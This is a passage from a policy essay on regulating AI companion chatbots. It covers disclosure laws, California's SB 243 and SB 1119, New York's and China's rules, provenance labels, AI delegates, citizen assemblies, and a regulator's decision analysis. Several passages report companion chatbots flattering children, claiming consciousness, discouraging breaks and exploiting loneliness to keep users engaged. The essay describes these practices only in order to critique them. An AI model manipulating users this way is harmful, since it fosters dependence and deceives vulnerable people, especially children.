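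Audits returned within a year, this time for chatbots that children use. In September 2026 California also barred certain online platforms from offering autoplay and recommended feeds to users under 16. By then thousands of teenagers, schools and states were suing social media companies. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that one company had agreed in August to pay up to $17.1 billion. Lawsuits on this scale may deter companies more than any fine, but they came only after many children had grown up with the products.

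Evidence from video games gives some reason to doubt that time limits work. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common in the part of the industry they studied. Their data covered players of all ages, so the researchers could have missed a fall among minors alone.

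### Changing what the product may do

By late 2026 New York, California and China had all made rules for AI companions.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Remind users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Tell users it is AI if they might think otherwise; have a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
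| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Remind users after two hours; step in at signs of dependence; offer no virtual partners to minors | Fines, suspension or closure |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | Offer minors no "unsafe" features, such as flattery or claims of a personal relationship | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | January 2027, but most duties from July | Limit children by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day; assess risks; commission audits | Up to $15,000 per affected child; some families can sue |

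The earliest American laws rely heavily on disclosure. The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice wherever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Few companies have much reason to evade this requirement, because such notices cost them very little. The notices help people who have been deceived, but most people attached to a companion know it is an AI. In The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’*, a user of the Chinese chatbot Doubao mourns "my AI lover", so a reminder every two hours would not have told that user anything new.

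The newer laws change how chatbots behave. California's SB 1119 is named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents are suing OpenAI. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, discouraging breaks, praising the child excessively or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. By default, the chatbot also may not keep a lasting memory of earlier conversations, though the rules differ for those aged 16 and over. New York's ban will cover using anything a minor revealed about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Limits on memory could matter more than any reminder, because a companion that forgets earlier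 conversations is much less like a friend.

The bans on AI systems claiming to be conscious also address what people believe. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots strengthened the belief that AI is conscious, and a chatbot that never claims to have feelings could have much the same effect through its manner.

Companies and users can get round these rules. SB 243 gave minors extra protection only if the company knew their age, so companies were better off not finding out. SB 1119 closes this gap by making companies either check ages or treat every user as a child. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) explains that New York will require "reasonable" checks that do not rely only on what users say. Such checks make adults give up some privacy, and a teenager can still borrow a parent's account or download a model that runs on a home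 computer.

Exemptions leave other gaps. China's rules exempt educational services, and SB 1119 exempts certain educational chatbots, so an AI tutor could fall outside both, even if a pupil confided in it every evening. New York's second law is broader and may cover the tutor. But it also bars chatbots from acting as an authority figure or presenting opinions of their own, which would make it awkward for the tutor to tell a pupil that an essay is weak. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the industry group Tech:NYC as objecting that children should not lose tools that help them learn.

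Vague rules make companies cautious. New York's law leaves several terms undefined, and a policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Companies facing such uncertainty may withdraw a feature for everyone, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did in China with customisable characters. China's rules ban virtual partners only for minors, but services for adults must not "induce emotional dependence". The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* notes that people had also used the feature to create tutors and personal assistants.

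For text, music and images, the equivalent of disclosure is a provenance label, which records how something was made. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers have since changed parts of the Act's timetable. A mark may be a pattern hidden in the pixels or word choice, or a record attached to the file. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and rewriting a text can destroy the pattern.

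Labels on AI-made work are most effective when the people releasing it don't want to deceive anyone. Fraudsters who upload songs for bots to play will not label them, and listeners who get used to labels may assume that a human made any unlabelled song. Labels also affect people's choices only as long as they care who made the work.

Most of these rules are too new for a fair test of their effects, and some of the planned data will not measure the right thing. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because users are more distressed or because companies detect distress better, and it doesn't measure whether users have more friends. SB 1119 will at least require independent audits of risks to children, but companies have until 2029 to commission the first.

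### Keeping people available

A rule that makes AI less attractive helps only if people have something else to turn to. One user in Jiangxi province, who was losing an AI companion in July 2026, said that human love is a luxury and that anyone not born with it will find it hard to acquire later. Withdrawing the companion from someone in that position takes away a source of comfort and does not help them find a friend.

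Governments can pay to keep human alternatives available. In the earlier example of the city that stopped training mathematics tutors, keeping 20 of the original 200 in work at £40,000 each would cost £800,000 a year. The city could then get back to 200 in ten years, if numbers again doubled every three years. Keeping 50 would cost £2 million a year and cut the recovery to six years. Voters may resent paying for this insurance if the AI tutor never fails. The tutors also need real pupils, or they will lose their skills.

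Sahoo proposes that companies using AI in creative fields share licensing revenue with artists, so that people can still make a living from creative work. Deciding who gets the money is difficult. If the scheme raised £10 million, splitting it equally among 50,000 musicians would give each £200, too little to keep anyone in the profession. Limiting it to 500 musicians would give each £20,000, but someone would have to choose them. Paying by number of plays avoids that choice but attracts the same bots that already defraud streaming services.

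Duvenaud told Wiblin about a different approach. A project called Workshop Labs is trying to let people create and own digital copies of their expertise. An experienced tutor could then earn money from an AI version of herself. This would protect her income and some of her influence, but her copy might leave even less work for the next generation of tutors.

Providing more meeting places is easier to test. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the people who gave up AI assistants spent more time with other people, which suggests that some already had people they could see. A council could open evening clubs in a randomly chosen half of its districts, then compare how much time people in districts with and without clubs spend with AI companions and with each other. If the clubs stayed empty, a shortage of places to meet was probably not the main reason people talked to AI companions.

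### Giving people more say

Kulveit and colleagues want democratic processes that are faster and more representative, laws and institutions that people can understand without AI, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They warn that making governments more responsive is not enough, because if AI has already changed what voters want, a more direct democracy will carry out those wishes more quickly.

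They also suggest AI delegates, systems that faithfully represent one person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. The tenant who lost every flat to faster applicants could have a delegate reply to letting agents for her, negotiate the rent and warn her about a bad contract. But if the company behind the delegate also took commission from landlords, she could not easily tell whose interests it served. Wealthier tenants could also afford better delegates. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves, because citizens could use them to organise effective protests or a coup.

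A delegate can also represent its owner faithfully and still reinforce a change in what the owner wants. The retired engineer's delegate, for example, would help him spend his savings on his AI companion. One safeguard would be for the delegate to ask him each year what he wants and show him what he wanted before.

Sahoo has the most detailed plan for collective decisions about culture. It has four tiers:

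- Each country measures human influence on its culture, using the index described earlier, and companies with a wide cultural reach report to it every quarter.
- Citizens chosen by lot sit in assemblies that decide which uses of AI are acceptable, and regulators have to follow their decisions.
- Regulators turn those decisions into enforceable standards. Communities can refuse to let companies train AI on their cultural materials, and AI companions may not exploit loneliness to keep people talking.
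- An international body coordinates the rules and can recommend a pause on high-risk uses. It gives countries votes according to their cultural diversity, not their wealth.

The assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, which Sahoo admits is too slow for AI. Adele Lopez, for example, studied mystical chatbot personas that spread and began to decline within about four months. Sahoo would therefore require companies to show that any new class of AI system with cultural influence is safe, and to get approval, before releasing it. Sahoo also offers a proof that a new class causes no cultural disempowerment during the review, but this is true only because nobody can use the new systems yet. The proof leaves out the benefits people miss while they wait and assumes that nobody turns to an unapproved version.

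Approval by class would also be hard to apply, because most people who use AI for company turn to general assistants. An assembly could spend a year deciding whether to approve companion apps while people went on confiding in assistants that already had approval.

Sahoo acknowledges other weaknesses. Organised groups could capture an assembly, and poorer countries may lack the staff to run the system. Asking what "the community" values can fix in place one version of an identity that its members disagree about. For example, a grandmother and her grandson may speak for the same minority but want opposite things. An assembly might also freely choose more AI. Sahoo would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it, and concedes that this tension has no clean solution. SB 1119 already contains limits on companions similar to some that Sahoo wants, and an ordinary legislature passed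 it without an index or an assembly. This suggests the standards are more practical than the system around them, at least for harms voters can already see.

### When protection becomes control

A government with the power to protect culture from AI can also use that power to decide what people may say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state which judges what culture is acceptable would gain unprecedented power over how its citizens understand the world. Correcting the culture would then depend on a state that was coming to need its citizens less.

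China's rules combine both purposes. They require companies to help users in distress and let users delete their conversations, and they also forbid digital humans from producing content that incites subversion of state power. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security as well as people's rights among the official aims. Birth rates may be another motive. In Hindustan Times' *China becomes first country to regulate AI companion apps*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says regulators worry about AI relationships taking people "out of the marriage market". A lonely user may benefit from such rules even if the government mainly wants her to have children, but she has little power to object to that aim.

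Rules about business practices carry less of this risk than rules about ideas. A limit on push notifications applies equally to chatbots that praise the government and chatbots that mock it, whereas a ban on undefined "emotional appeals" gives officials more room to choose whom to punish. But the two kinds of rule overlap. The Electronic Frontier Foundation regarded limits on rewards as limits on speech, and a law that stops a chatbot from telling a child it is conscious takes a side on a question that scientists have not settled. That law seems defensible, because a company has an obvious interest in making the claim and a child has no way to check it. It would be harder to defend if it applied to adults or to research.

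An expiry date makes any of these powers less dangerous. California has banned the sale of toys with chatbots for children under 16, but only for four years. To extend the ban, supporters will have to persuade the legislature again, with four more years of evidence available.

### Competition between countries

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that countries can limit AI by acting alone. If some give up AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. This is a strong objection to limits on automation in factories or armies, but a weaker one to rules about AI companions. China's whole digital human industry was worth about 4.1 billion yuan in 2024, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Its *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) puts the expected value of China's AI market in 2025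 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, roughly 300 times as much. China could therefore restrict companions severely without giving up much economic power.

Countries can also protect their own people while exporting the product. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the first draft of China's rules did not cover services aimed at users abroad. But a large market can influence products beyond its borders. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) notes that California's laws have an unusually large effect on the global industry because so many technology companies are based there. OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119 on the day the governor signed it.

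Events in September 2026 briefly tested whether competitors can restrain themselves on something that matters more to them, the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to coordinate on that pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. At the end of the month, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Trump has also dismissed concerns about AI and warned states not to regulate it.

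Competitors can therefore agree in public that they should slow down, even though the argument about growth incentives might suggest otherwise. But a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, and a voluntary promise gives it little assurance. Davidson hopes that a handful of leading developers could keep a bargain, but this has not yet been tested in the hardest case, where one of them could gain a large lead by breaking it.

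### A regulator and a companion app

Suppose an AI companion app has a million users. A regulator could limit its daily use and ban it from pleading with users to stay, or wait two years for a good study. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, argues against waiting in WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025), saying that leaders "cannot afford to delay action" because the consequences for families are devastating.

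The regulator has alarming figures but little evidence of what caused them. Xinhua reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI. The survey can't show whether AI made them feel that way or they already found people disappointing.

To compare her options, she guesses that the limits would save 10,000 people a year from becoming seriously isolated if the app is harmful, and deprive 5,000 lonely people a year of real comfort if it is harmless. She counts each person equally. Over two years, acting now would spare 20,000 people if the app is harmful and hurt 10,000 if it is not. Acting now is therefore better if the chance of harm is above one in three.

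That result assumes that she can correct either mistake after two years. If the app is harmful and she waits, another 20,000 people might stay isolated even after the limits take effect, because they have lost touch with their friends. If she acts and the app is harmless, the limits might stay in force for ten years because no politician wants to repeal a law that protects lonely people. The limits would then hurt 50,000 people instead of 10,000.

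| What she can undo after two years | Acting now is better if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| Both the harm and the limits | 33% |
| The limits, but only part of the harm | 20% |
| Only part of the harm, and not the limits | 56% |

Her decision depends as much on whether she can remove the limits as on whether people can recover from the harm. Those who worry about lock-in usually emphasise the harm. An expiry date on the limits would move her case from the last row of the table to the one above, and make it reasonable for her to act on much weaker evidence.

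She can also get better evidence by acting in stages. If she applied the limits to a random half of new adult users, after six months she could compare how lonely the two groups were and how often they met other people. About 1,600 people in each group would give her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect Zhao and colleagues found. The app could easily recruit that many, though she would need more to allow for dropouts. The company might quietly make the limited version worse in other ways, so someone independent should run the trial.

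Children are a harder case because they are less able to judge how a companion is affecting them, and slow harms would last longer. She could reasonably apply the limits to all children at once, with an expiry date, even though she would learn less that way. She should avoid suddenly cutting off people who already rely on the app. When Chinese companies withdrew their AI characters, Doubao let users export their data until mid-October, but a record of old conversations did not replace the companion. She could give existing users several months' notice, and human support if they wanted it.

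The regulator's trial would still miss any change in norms. A teenager whose app switches off after two hours gains little if all her friends are still talking to theirs. To find out whether the limits change norms, the regulator would have to apply them to whole towns chosen at random, then ask people there and in towns without the limits whether they think less of someone who prefers an AI companion to a friend.
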